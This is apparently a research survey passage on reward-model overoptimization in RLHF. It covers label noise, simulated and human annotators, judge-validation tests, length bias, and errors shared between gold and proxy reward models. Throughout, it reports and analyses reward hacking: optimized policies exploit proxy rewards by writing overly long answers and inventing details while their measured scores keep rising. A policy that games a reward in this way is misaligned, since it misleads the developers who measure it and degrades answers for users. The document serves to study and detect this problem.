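In the ranking test, crowdworkers judged models trained on crowdworkers' labels. Dubois and colleagues also had crowdworkers judge PPO policies trained on simulated labels. The starting model, SFT 10k, won 44% of its comparisons.

| Labels that trained the PPO policy | Agreement with the majority of three people | Win rate, judged by people | Did win rates fall under heavy optimization? |
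|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 66% | 55% | Yes |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 65% | 50% | No |
| Simulated pool, 25% flipped | about 58% | 43% | Yes |

The 58% is an estimate from applying the flips to the pool's 65% agreement. In the last column, the source that supplied the labels also judged the results, but the simulated pool judged without flips.

Crowdworkers judged the PPO policy trained on the noisy pool of simulated annotators to be no better than the starting model, although it had gained ten points when evaluated by the same pool. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from learning the simulated annotators' preferences. A gold-model experiment would have shown only the ten-point gain.

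In one of the paper's samples, training on either simulated or human labels made the answer longer and added false details. Asked "Who made Berlin?", SFT 10k replied that the German people did. The policy trained on simulated labels wrote a history with two invented tribes and a Roman town called "Berlinium", and the policy trained on human labels wrote one that wrongly described Otto von Bismarck as mayor. Dubois and colleagues were not sure that any of their methods had improved accuracy.

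AlpacaFarm could rank methods well and still train a poor policy, because a ranking stays correct if bad labels hurt every method by a similar amount. If PPO outperforms expert iteration on one set of labels, it will probably do so on worse labels too, and the developer can then retrain PPO on human data. But a policy deployed without that retraining keeps the errors it learned from the simulated labels.

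The simulated labels had two problems. First, flipping a quarter of the labels halves the average margin of preference, so a pair that annotators would split 60 to 40 comes out 55 to 45. Detecting a margin half as large takes four times as many labels, so on close pairs, 10,000 labels with a quarter flipped carry about as much information as 2,500 unflipped ones. Second, the simulated annotators had consistent preferences that differed from the crowdworkers'. This may be why the policy trained on GPT-4's labels, which had no flips, still finished five points behind the one trained on human labels. That gap is only about two standard errors, and the human-trained policy had the advantage of being judged by people from the group that had labeled its training data.

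Dubois and colleagues call this a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. Noise made the simulator behave more like human annotators but made its labels worse to learn from. Developers should use the noisy pool to predict how a method will behave with human labels, and the consistent GPT-4 prompt to train a good policy when they have no human labels.

### Agreement, ranking and the shape of the curve

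These results separate three standards for simulated annotators. The easiest to test is how often they agree with people on single comparisons, relative to how often people agree with each other. It is harder to test whether they rank training methods in the same order as people do, because researchers have to train and evaluate each method with both simulated and human labels. The third standard is whether win rates peak at the same amount of optimization as they do with human annotators, and then fall at a similar speed.

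A simulated annotator can meet one standard and fail another. The single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as often as another person did, but win rates measured with it kept rising where the human win rates fell. The noisy pool agreed with people less often but reproduced the fall. Choosing between the two by agreement rate would therefore have favored the one that missed the fall.

The scaling laws describe the curve, so they hold under human judgment only if the gold model meets the third standard. Even AlpacaFarm's noisy pool met it only loosely. PPO peaked after 40 to 80 steps with both kinds of label, but the KL penalty coefficient was 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for simulated ones, so the same number of steps may not have moved the policy the same distance from its starting point.

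Dubois and colleagues partly attribute the difference in coefficients to the scale of the reward. Flipped labels should shrink that scale. When a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, even the most obvious pair gets the right label only 75% of the time. The reward model then minimizes its loss by scoring the two responses log 3 (about 1.1) apart, however bad the worse one is. Smaller rewards need a smaller penalty to keep the two in the same balance. Whatever the cause, a developer who copied the simulator's setting into a run on human labels would have used a penalty ten times too weak.

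### The limits of AlpacaFarm

AlpacaFarm's human results come from a narrow setting. According to the paper's discussion of limitations, there were 13 crowdworkers, who seem to have preferred long answers. The instructions are fairly simple, and each conversation has a single turn. Every policy started from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

Dubois and colleagues checked whether their 805 instructions resembled real use by comparing them with 200 requests people typed into a public demo. Win rates on the two sets correlated strongly across 11 systems (r² = 0.97). But simulated annotators judged both sets, so the test shows that the instructions are similar and gives no evidence about human judges. The systems ranged from LLaMA 7B to GPT-4, and such a wide range of ability tends to raise a correlation.

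AlpacaFarm also assumes that the annotator is much more capable than the policy. GPT-4 is much more capable than the 7-billion-parameter model it judges, but a company training its strongest model has no stronger model to provide the labels. Dubois and colleagues suggest research on using the same model as annotator and policy.

### The alternative annotator test

Researchers often validate a model judge by measuring its correlation with human annotations, as Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) did for scores of argument quality in *STATe-of-Thoughts*. But a correlation or an agreement rate has no natural pass mark, because people also disagree with one another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed testing whether a language model represents a group of annotators at least as well as one of its members does.

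The test needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the language model, and the share who gave the same label as the person set aside.
3. Credit the model on every item where its share is at least as high as the person's, and credit the person where the reverse holds. Both get credit for a tie.
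4. Test whether the model's rate of credit is significantly above the person's rate minus an allowance, ε.
5. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance accounts for model labels being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs the most.

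The size of ε can decide the result. Suppose a model and a person each label 100 pairs, and the model matches the other annotators better than the person does on 15, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. Both get credit for ties, so the model scores 80 and the person 85, a 5-point lead with a standard error of 5.9 points. If ε is 0.2, the lead is two and a half standard errors below the 20-point allowance, and the model wins. If ε is 0.1, the lead is less than one standard error below the 10-point allowance, and the model does not win. The second result shows only that 100 pairs were too few to rule out a difference bigger than the allowance, not that the model is worse than the person.

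Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. No model passed on MT-Bench, the dataset closest to the preference labels used in training, where three experts had compared pairs of conversations. The experts agreed with one another on 66% of pairs. GPT-4o, the strongest model, matched their majority on 68%, but with a plain prompt it beat none of the three experts even at ε = 0.2. Sparse data may partly explain this. Each expert had judged only about 82 items, and a typical item had two judgments, so after setting one expert aside the test usually compared GPT-4o with a single remaining opinion.

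Simulated annotators agree with human preference labels about as often as they did three years ago. The best GPT-4 prompt in AlpacaFarm reached 68% agreement in 2023, and GPT-5.2 reached the same rate on the Arena-style comparisons described in the last section. The datasets differ, so this is only suggestive, but we would expect it if disagreement between people now limits the rate more than the quality of the judge does.

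A model can also pass the test without being any good if the human annotators are careless, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how much their annotators agree with each other along with the result.

### Validation when each person labels only a few items

The alternative annotator test needs enough judgments from each person to compare that person with the model. Preference datasets often contain only a few judgments from each of many people, and some don't identify who made them. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 of its 20 datasets did not meet the requirement. Its version of the test compares panels rather than individuals. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and compares agreement within the mixed panels with agreement within the all-human panels.

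The test measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, it lowers alpha by no more than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus the human alpha).

Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. When each model could use the best of up to five prompting techniques, the figure rose to 95, or 47%. The second figure is probably slightly too high, because more attempts give a model more chances to pass by luck. Results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a set of judgments about persuasiveness, where the human alpha was 0.31 and replacing one person with a model cut it to between 0.01 and 0.18.

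On MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences between responses, alpha among human annotators was only 0.28. Replacing one annotator with Gemini-3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33. Replacing one with either of two GPT-5.6 models lowered it to 0.24, and the small Llama-3.1-8B lowered it to 0.12. A strong model can therefore match the preferences annotators share better than a typical annotator does, but not all strong models do.

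Passing the test means less when human annotators hardly agree, because the allowed loss grows with their disagreement. In Omar and colleagues' artificial data, a model that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when alpha is above 0.2, but most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs, which include images, speech and video, fell below that threshold.

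A model can also pass when it is compared with all the annotators but fail with some groups of them. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers drew panels from all the annotators. When they tested the models against each of 13 demographic groups, only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed with Latinx annotators. The test can't detect mistakes that a model shares with the human annotators.

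Neither test is a good guide to the shape of the training curve. Calderon and colleagues proved that a model that always returns the annotators' majority vote gets the best possible score on their test. Such a model would be more consistent than any person, and in AlpacaFarm the more consistent annotator was the one whose win rates never fell. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter variant, in which a model also fails if it makes the panel more consistent than people are. They designed it for studies where disagreement itself matters, but it would suit a simulator of human raters better than the standard version. They have tried it only on artificial data.

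## Label noise and disagreement among annotators

In AlpacaFarm, win rate eventually declined with every source of labels except the most consistent one, so inconsistent labels may contribute to overoptimization. Gao and colleagues' experiments did not include this inconsistency, because they always labeled the response with the higher gold-model score as preferred. Human annotators disagree with each other, and the same person may choose differently on another day. If that variation makes quality peak earlier, the gold-model curves put the peak too late for any run trained on human labels.

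### Three sources of labels compared

Dubois and colleagues ran the same training methods on three sources of labels. They increased the strength of optimization in steps, by using more PPO training or more samples for best-of-n and expert iteration, and plotted each policy's win rate against its average proxy score.

| Source of training labels | Judge of the policies | Win rate as the proxy score rises |
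|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers | Rises, then falls |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% of labels flipped | The same 13, without flips | Rises, then falls |
| One GPT-4 prompt | The same prompt | Rises without falling |

A developer who had only the GPT-4 results would have optimized for too long and strongly favored best-of-1024 over PPO, although crowdworkers preferred PPO.

Dubois and colleagues published their curves as plots, but they give win rates for two points on the human best-of-n curve. Best-of-16 won 51% of its comparisons and best-of-1024 won 50.7%, up from 44.3% for the starting model. If Gao's best-of-n formula holds for people, these nearly equal win rates put the peak about midway between the two points in d, the square root of the KL divergence, which is about 3.6 nats or roughly 100 samples. But each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the true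 curve could still be rising slowly at 1,024 samples. PPO probably accounts for more of the fall visible in the plots, since its runs lasted 390 steps and usually peaked very early.

### How much the labels varied

Dubois and colleagues suspected that variation in the labels partly caused the human decline. To measure it, they compared one label from each source with the majority of three others from the same source. They call the rate of disagreement the variance.

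The variance is higher than the error rate of a single label, because the majority can be wrong too. If, as in the last section, every pair has a better response and each label independently picks the wrong one with probability e, then the majority of three labels is wrong with probability m = 3e² − 2e³, and a fourth label differs from that majority with probability e(1 − m) + (1 − e)m. The third column below gives the value of e at which this probability equals the variance.

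| Source of labels | Variance | Implied error rate of one label |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated pool, 25% flipped | 0.43 | 35% |
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | 27% |
| Simulated pool, no flips | 0.26 | 20% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | 8% |

The two rows for the simulated pool are consistent, because flipping a quarter of the labels from a source that errs 20% of the time gives an error rate of 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 35%.

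In an appendix, Dubois and colleagues separated the effect of the label flips from the effect of using 13 annotators. They trained reward models on labels from the pool and from the single GPT-4 prompt, each with and without flips, and optimized against them with best-of-n. Without flips, win rates kept rising with more samples for both sources. The flips caused most of the decline in win rates, and the decline was strongest when flips were combined with the 13 annotators. When they varied the flip rate, win rates fell at 25% and 35% but not at 0% or 17.5%.

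The 17.5% result suggests that variance alone doesn't explain the human decline. If the researchers applied those flips to the pool's labels, the error rate would have been about 30% and the variance about 0.39, compared with 0.35 for the crowdworkers, so labels noisier than human ones produced no decline in the simulator. Human preferences may be harder for a reward model to learn than GPT-4's, or human errors may do more damage than random flips at the same rate.

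### How random errors become errors that a policy can exploit

Gao and colleagues showed that noise in the proxy's score slows improvement without reversing it, provided that the noise is independent of quality and either normally distributed or very small. Label errors may not produce this kind of noise. A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so if flipped labels cause it to overrate some feature, it does so consistently, and the policy learns to produce that feature.

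Length is one such feature. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons after swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with half of them swapped. Labels carry no information once half are swapped, so the reward model tended to score longer answers higher even when it had learned only from noise.

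The researchers also measured the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Swapping 16% of labels halved the gap for DeBERTa, a small model, and swapping 33% halved it for Gemma-2-2B, a larger one. Some of this shrinkage is unavoidable. If people prefer one response 95% of the time, swapping 15% of labels reduces that rate to about 81%, and a reward model that learns the new rate perfectly will halve its score gap. If people like the two responses almost equally, the gap halves when 25% of labels are swapped. A smaller gap does no harm if the order of the responses stays correct, so the growing reliance on length is more worrying.

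Ordinary accuracy tests can miss the problem, because accuracy did not track the score gap. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of its training labels with arbitrary ones, much as Dubois and colleagues had done with coin tosses. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84% to 76%. A developer might accept that loss without knowing how the reward model would score the unusual text that a heavily optimized policy writes.

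### Why a decline can also appear without noise

AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 labels and Gao's gold labels were equally consistent, but only Gao's led to a decline. The two results are compatible if overoptimization depends on how well the proxy has learned the preferences behind its labels. A proxy can learn them badly because it is too small, has seen too few comparisons, or was trained on comparisons that contain errors.

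Gao's proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the researchers optimized against them with up to 60,000 samples. AlpacaFarm's reward model had 7 billion parameters, and best-of-n stopped at 1,024 samples. A decline could therefore occur with GPT-4's labels, but beyond the range that Dubois and colleagues tested. In the earlier best-of-n example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve peaks at n = 147 and is only 5% lower at n = 1,024. If noise lowers α and raises β by a fifth each, to 0.8 and 0.3, the peak moves to about n = 15 and is about half as high, and by n = 1,024 the policy has lost two-thirds of its best gain. These coefficients are invented, since Dubois and colleagues did not fit Gao's formula, but they show how a modest change could move a peak from outside the tested range to inside it.

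The two causes lead to different advice for a run that learns from people. If the proxy is too small, a larger one lets the developer optimize further, and the gold-model curves can suggest how much further. If the labels are noisy, a larger proxy cannot recover the information lost to labeling errors. AlpacaFarm's reward model was larger than any of Gao's proxies and learned from 10,000 human labels, but the policies optimized against it still declined.

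More labels help, but noise makes each one less useful. Flipping a quarter of them quadruples the number needed on close pairs, and flipping 35% multiplies it by 11. Gao's proxies learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 clean comparisons. With 25% flipped, that threshold would be about 8,000, not far below AlpacaFarm's total. Gao and colleagues also found that training for four passes on the same comparisons did not change the gold score, while one pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better.

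Runs with human labels usually have both problems, so quality should peak earlier than a gold-model curve predicts for the same number of comparisons. A reward model's loss on held-out comparisons may capture their combined effect. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and amount of data, and found weak evidence for this.

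### Gold-model experiments with flipped labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with openly available models and added label noise. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that Dubois and colleagues had trained on human preferences. They trained proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 46,000 comparisons, once with clean labels and once with 25% of the labels wrong. They then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. For best-of-n, they used up to 12,500 samples, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.4 nats from the initial policy.

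Coste and colleagues found it difficult to observe overoptimization under best-of-n without added noise, and used the noisy labels to make it visible. This agrees with AlpacaFarm's ablation, although the two studies are not fully independent because they share instructions and human preference data. Coste and colleagues do not report where the peaks occurred, so their results show that noise brings the decline within 8.4 nats but not how far the peak moved.

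Noise also made PPO harder to control. With 25% of labels wrong and a single reward model, the researchers needed a KL penalty coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate the decline, which substantially reduced the policy's final quality.

Their main remedy was an ensemble of five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to their variance. Suppose the five models score one response 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4, and all score another response 1.5. The average is higher for the first response, 1.6 to 1.5, because one model overrates it. The lowest score is higher for the second, 1.5 to 1, and so is the average with the variance penalty.

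| | Clean labels | 25% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Best gain from an ensemble over a single reward model, best-of-n | about 30% | about 75% |
| Decline when using the average score, best-of-n | No | Yes |
| Decline when using the lowest score or the variance penalty, best-of-n | No | No |

The five reward models disagreed much more from the start when their labels were noisy. This explains why the two cautious methods helped more with noise, and it suggests that label errors lead each model to make somewhat different mistakes. Averaging was not enough, perhaps because all five models had learned from the same wrong labels. The pattern was similar at a higher noise level of 35%.

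Even with clean labels, some of the five models overoptimized and others did not. The model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, which counts against Gao's hypothesis, at least for small differences in loss. The variation also means that the peak for any single reward model depends partly on chance, which a curve averaged over several models hides.

### How human errors differ from random flips

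Coste and colleagues chose 25% label noise because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. But if two labels each independently have a 25% chance of being wrong, they disagree 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). They therefore agree on 62.5% of pairs, near the bottom of the 60–75% range of human agreement that Coste and colleagues cite. The researchers in Stiennon's summarization project agreed with one another 73% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 16%. With 35% of labels wrong, agreement would be under 55%, below the human range.

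Random flips also distribute errors unrealistically, though they remain a standard substitute for human disagreement, as in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026). A uniform flip is as likely to reverse an obvious choice as a close one, whereas *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. Almost nobody would prefer the garbled summaries that Stiennon's 250-nat policy wrote, so human labels should teach a reward model to reject terrible text more firmly than flipped labels do. The synthetic studies may therefore exaggerate how badly noise affects the far end of the curve. Sampling labels according to the gold model's confidence, as Aouad and colleagues did, is more realistic because it puts the errors mainly on close pairs.

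*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured human variation directly by having 10 people repeat 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The gap is in the expected direction, but the percentages imply groups of only 46 and 29 comparisons, so it could be due to chance.

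Some apparent disagreement comes from which answers annotators are allowed to give. In an evaluation of research ideas for *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two human annotators gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they chose opposite sides on just 10% of pairs. In the remaining cases, one called a tie and the other did not. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers could not call a tie. They could mark a response as slightly better, and did so for about 18% of pairs, but Dubois and colleagues treated those choices like any other. A rater who sees no difference but has to choose will pick almost at random, which adds label noise.

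Current language models agree with each other more often than people do. The two model judges in the research-idea study gave the same verdict 82% of the time, and *TaP* (2025) found over 90% agreement among model annotators on 300 samples, far above the human rate. Agreement depends on the question, and in another comparison in *Distill, Debate, Discover* it fell to about 70% when the judges rated ideas for significance or clarity. Even so, replacing one simulated annotator with several different models probably would not reproduce human variation without added noise.

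### Stable disagreement between people

People can also disagree because they want different things. Collecting enough labels averages out random noise, but it doesn't remove this kind of disagreement.

Suppose half of the raters want brief answers and half want detailed ones. They compare three answers to the same question, and the numbers show how much each half values each answer.

| Answer | Raters who want brevity | Raters who want detail |
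|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | −2 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Long | −2 | 2 |

If the raters choose according to the logistic formula that reward models use, the short and long answers split the votes evenly. The medium answer beats the short one 18% of the time among raters who want brevity and 92% of the time among those who want detail, or 55% overall. By symmetry, it also beats the long answer 55% of the time overall. A reward model trained on these votes scores the medium answer about 0.2 above the other two, and a policy optimized against it will write medium answers for everyone, even though each half of the raters would choose its own favorite over the medium answer 82% of the time.

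We could not tell this from the votes alone, because the split between the short and long answers would also be even if nobody had a preference. Collecting a million more votes would only measure the split more precisely.

The reward model also loses information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose 60% of raters value answer X above answer Y by 2, and the other 40% value Y above X by 4. X wins 54% of the votes, although Y has the higher average value by 0.4. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that training on mixed comparisons like these amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others.

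Wang and colleagues looked for stable disagreement in two datasets with several human judgments of each item. In HelpSteer2, where people rated responses from 0 to 4, the helpfulness ratings differed by at least 2 points on 43% of responses, and 24% received both low and high ratings. In MultiPref, where people compared two responses, annotators preferred different responses in 46% of pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that disagreement often has a clear structure and is more than small fluctuations around an average.

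Random error could explain more of this disagreement than it seems to. If four people judge each pair and each independently picks the wrong side 14% of the time, they will split on about 45% of pairs even though they all have the same preferences. The retest study implies that one person's choices also vary a lot. If a person departs at random from a settled preference 20% of the time, two sittings will agree on 68% of pairs, as they did in that study. Two people with identical preferences would also agree only 68% of the time, which is within the usual range for annotators. These figures do not rule out stable disagreement, because the retest study used a different task and had only 75 comparisons, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%. Measuring stable disagreement would require asking several people to judge the same pairs twice and checking whether they agree with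 themselves more than with each other.

Stable disagreement probably lowers the curve without making it turn downward, provided that the people judging the policy have the same mix of tastes as those who labelled the data. In the example above, the medium answer keeps winning 55% of the time however far optimization goes. AlpacaFarm's ablation fits this account, because its 13 simulated annotators had different preferences, but win rates kept rising when the same pool supplied unflipped labels and judged the results. If the mix changes so that four-fifths of the eventual users want brevity, the medium answer wins only 33% of its comparisons with the short one. Further optimization would then make the policy worse for its users, while the original labelers' ratings continued to improve.

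## Errors that the gold and proxy models share

Researchers can add label noise to a gold-model experiment by flipping labels. Errors that the gold and proxy models share are harder to study because they raise both scores, so researchers can't detect them from the results. Gao and colleagues identified this risk but did not measure it.

### A worked model with normal distributions

Let h be the value people place on a response, s an error that both models make, and e an error that only the proxy makes:

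gold = h + s

proxy = h + s + e

Suppose the proxy score is the sum of human value h, an error shared with the gold model, and the proxy's own error. If these are independent and normally distributed with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, half of the proxy score's variance comes from h and a quarter from each error. Selecting for a high proxy score divides the gain in the same proportions. A policy that gains 2 on the proxy gains 1 in human value, 0.5 in shared error and 0.5 in the proxy's own error, so its gold score, which includes the shared error, rises by 1.5.

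The experiment would report that the policy fell 0.5 short of the proxy's prediction, but for people the shortfall is 1.

A better proxy makes the gold score more misleading. If a larger proxy copies the gold model perfectly, e disappears, and a proxy gain of 2 gives a gold gain of 2 but a human gain of only 1.33. People benefit from the larger proxy, but a third of the reported gold gain is absent from human judgment, and the experiment detects no shortfall. The shortfall it misses grows from 0.5 to 0.67.

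More gold-model data can't reveal the size of s, because any other split of the gold score's variance (1.5 in this example) between h and s would produce the same curves.

### A decline that only people would notice

In this model, the shared error lowers the human curve but does not make it peak. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy has the same effect. The curve can peak if the shared error grows as the policy moves away from the responses that people compared.

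For example, let x be the increase in the average length of a policy's answers, in standard deviations of the starting policy's lengths. If nothing else about the answers changes, the KL divergence from the starting policy is x²/2 nats. Suppose the gain under human judgment is x − 0.25x², so that extra length helps at first and then hurts. The gold model was trained mostly on answers of ordinary length, so it underestimates the harm, and its gain is x − 0.1x². The proxy misses the harm entirely, and its gain is x.

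| x | KL (nats) | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Human gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 5 | 2.5 | −1.25 |

Both curves follow Gao's best-of-n formula with the same α, but β is 0.5 for human value and 0.2 for gold reward. Human value peaks at 2 nats and gold reward at 12.5. Beyond 8 nats, people judge the answers worse than the starting policy's, so a developer who trained to the gold peak would end up with a worse model than the one they started with.

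Testing the gold model on ordinary responses would not expose the problem. In this example, people prefer the shorter of two answers only when the two lengths, each measured in standard deviations above average, add up to more than four. The gold model's preference therefore differs from people's on only about one in 400 pairs written by the starting policy. The numbers are invented, but Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments in the InstructGPT setting, they had seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would prefer short ones. Their gold model was a reward model from that setting.

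### Length bias in reward models

Stiennon and colleagues ran a test that separates people's real preference for longer text from a reward model's exaggeration of it. Labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and other labelers chose between the original and edited versions without knowing which was which. When the edit shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7B reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. An appendix gives slightly different figures and includes the smaller model.

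| Share that preferred the edited summary | People | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit made the summary shorter | 76.2% | 63.6% | 66.0% |
| Edit made the summary longer | 88.6% | 86.8% | 89.2% |

Both models were within two points of people on the edits that added words, and at least ten points below them on the edits that removed words. The larger model has five times as many parameters but closed only about a fifth of the gap. It did worse than the smaller model on another test, which compared each post's title with the same title repeated twice. The 1.3B model scored the single title higher 85% of the time, and the 6.7B model did so 58% of the time. A large gold model can therefore have faults that a small proxy would not have developed by itself, and the proxy learns them from the gold model's labels.

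*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) looked for length bias in reward models built on LLaMA-7B. It used three sets of comparisons: human judgments from WebGPT, Stack Exchange answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD, in which a language model was told to write good and bad responses.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer was the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
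| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

To calculate the last row, the researchers grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT it hardly rose, so almost all of the gain came from longer answers.

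People chose the longer WebGPT answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the reward models' scores were strongly correlated with length. Singhal and colleagues traced this exaggeration to how the reward models were trained. The models learned little from most of the comparisons, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favor longer answers. A gold model is trained on human comparisons in the same way, so it probably exaggerates the preference for length too.

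Removing the length bias is difficult. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers had no advantage, the correlation between length and reward disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing.

Singhal and colleagues also trained policies with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators preferred these policies to the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets, almost the same as the 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained against real reward models. The simulated annotators may share the reward models' length bias, as Singhal and colleagues warn, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons,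 although those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's. Some extra length is useful to readers, and the shared error is the amount by which the models overvalue it.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Length is one error that researchers knew to look for. Agreement rates give a rough estimate of the total overlap. Suppose, as in earlier sections, that every pair has a better response and that people err independently of one another and of the models. If two models also err independently of each other, the rate P at which they agree satisfies

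2P − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1) / (2c − 1)

where a and b are the models' rates of agreement with people, and c is the rate at which people agree with one another. The formula still holds when some pairs are harder than others, provided that difficulty affects people and models in the same proportion.

On summaries from the 1.3B supervised model, Stiennon's two reward models agreed with labelers on 65.8% and 70.8% of pairs, and labelers agreed with one another on 68.6%. The formula predicts that the two models would agree with each other on 68% of pairs, but they agreed on 78.8%. These rates imply that both models were wrong on about 9% of pairs, compared with the 4% expected if their errors were independent, and that the smaller model was wrong on more than half of the pairs the larger one got wrong. These estimates are rough because each agreement rate has a standard error of about two percentage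 points. The overlap is unsurprising, since both models learned from the same human labels. A proxy in Gao's design is tied more closely to its gold model, because it learns directly from the gold model's labels.

Mistakes also overlap between models from different companies. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, prompted several language models to judge whether the content of summaries from the SEAHORSE dataset was attributable to their source articles. Each model matched the dataset's human labels on 70% to 74% of examples, and human raters agreed with one another on 73%. If the models' mistakes were independent, two of them would agree on 68% to 75% of examples. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 89%. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that the models rely on similar features of the text. The task was a factual check by prompted models, so the figure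 may not carry over to reward models that score preferences. Still, it suggests that choosing a gold model from another developer would not guarantee independent errors.

### Shared pretraining

Reward models are built from language models pretrained on large amounts of text, and this pretraining is another source of shared errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) isolated its effect. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. The resulting 25 reward models per task and size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons.

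The researchers next had one reward model pick the best of 64 Reddit summaries and had the others score its choice. These results are for the largest size, 3 billion parameters.

| Reward model that scored the chosen summary | Average score | Gain over a single summary |
|---|---|---|
| The one that chose it | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Others from the same pretraining run | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Others from different pretraining runs | 2.35 | 1.68 |

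The chosen response scored 0.25 lower than the selecting model had predicted when judged by models from the same pretraining run, and 0.53 lower when judged by models from different runs. Judging with models from the same run therefore captures only about half of the shortfall measured with models from different runs. This difference appeared at all three sizes. The true shortfall for human readers is probably larger than 0.53, because models from different runs still share an architecture, a type of pretraining text and a set of human labels.

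Eisenstein and colleagues point out that shared errors affect Bai and colleagues' test with two reward models. Both were pretrained on the same data, so the gap between their scores may understate overoptimization. Gao and colleagues' gold and proxy models differ in size, so they don't start from the same pretrained model, but they all belong to the GPT-3 series.

Judges trained on different data can also rate the same policies differently. Eisenstein and colleagues scored policies trained with reinforcement learning using two judges. One was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data as the smaller proxy models, and the other was PaLM-2, a Google language model that had not seen those data. For single 3B reward models on the Reddit task, the average T5 reward kept rising as the researchers weakened the KL penalty, from 1.59 to 1.73 at the last step. The PaLM-2 evaluation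 showed more reward hacking, with win rates that fell as KL divergence grew. The comparison is imperfect because one measure is an average score and the other a win rate, and PaLM-2 has its own biases. Still, the pattern matches the length example, where scores from a judge that shares the proxy's errors keep improving after another judge's scores have stopped.

### Errors that ensembles do not remove

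An ensemble of reward models can cancel only the errors that its members don't share. Coste and colleagues used cautious ensembles to avoid a decline in gold score under best-of-n, but all the members had the same pretrained base and learned from the same gold labels. The gold model also judged the result, so the experiment could not detect a mistake that every member had learned from the labels.

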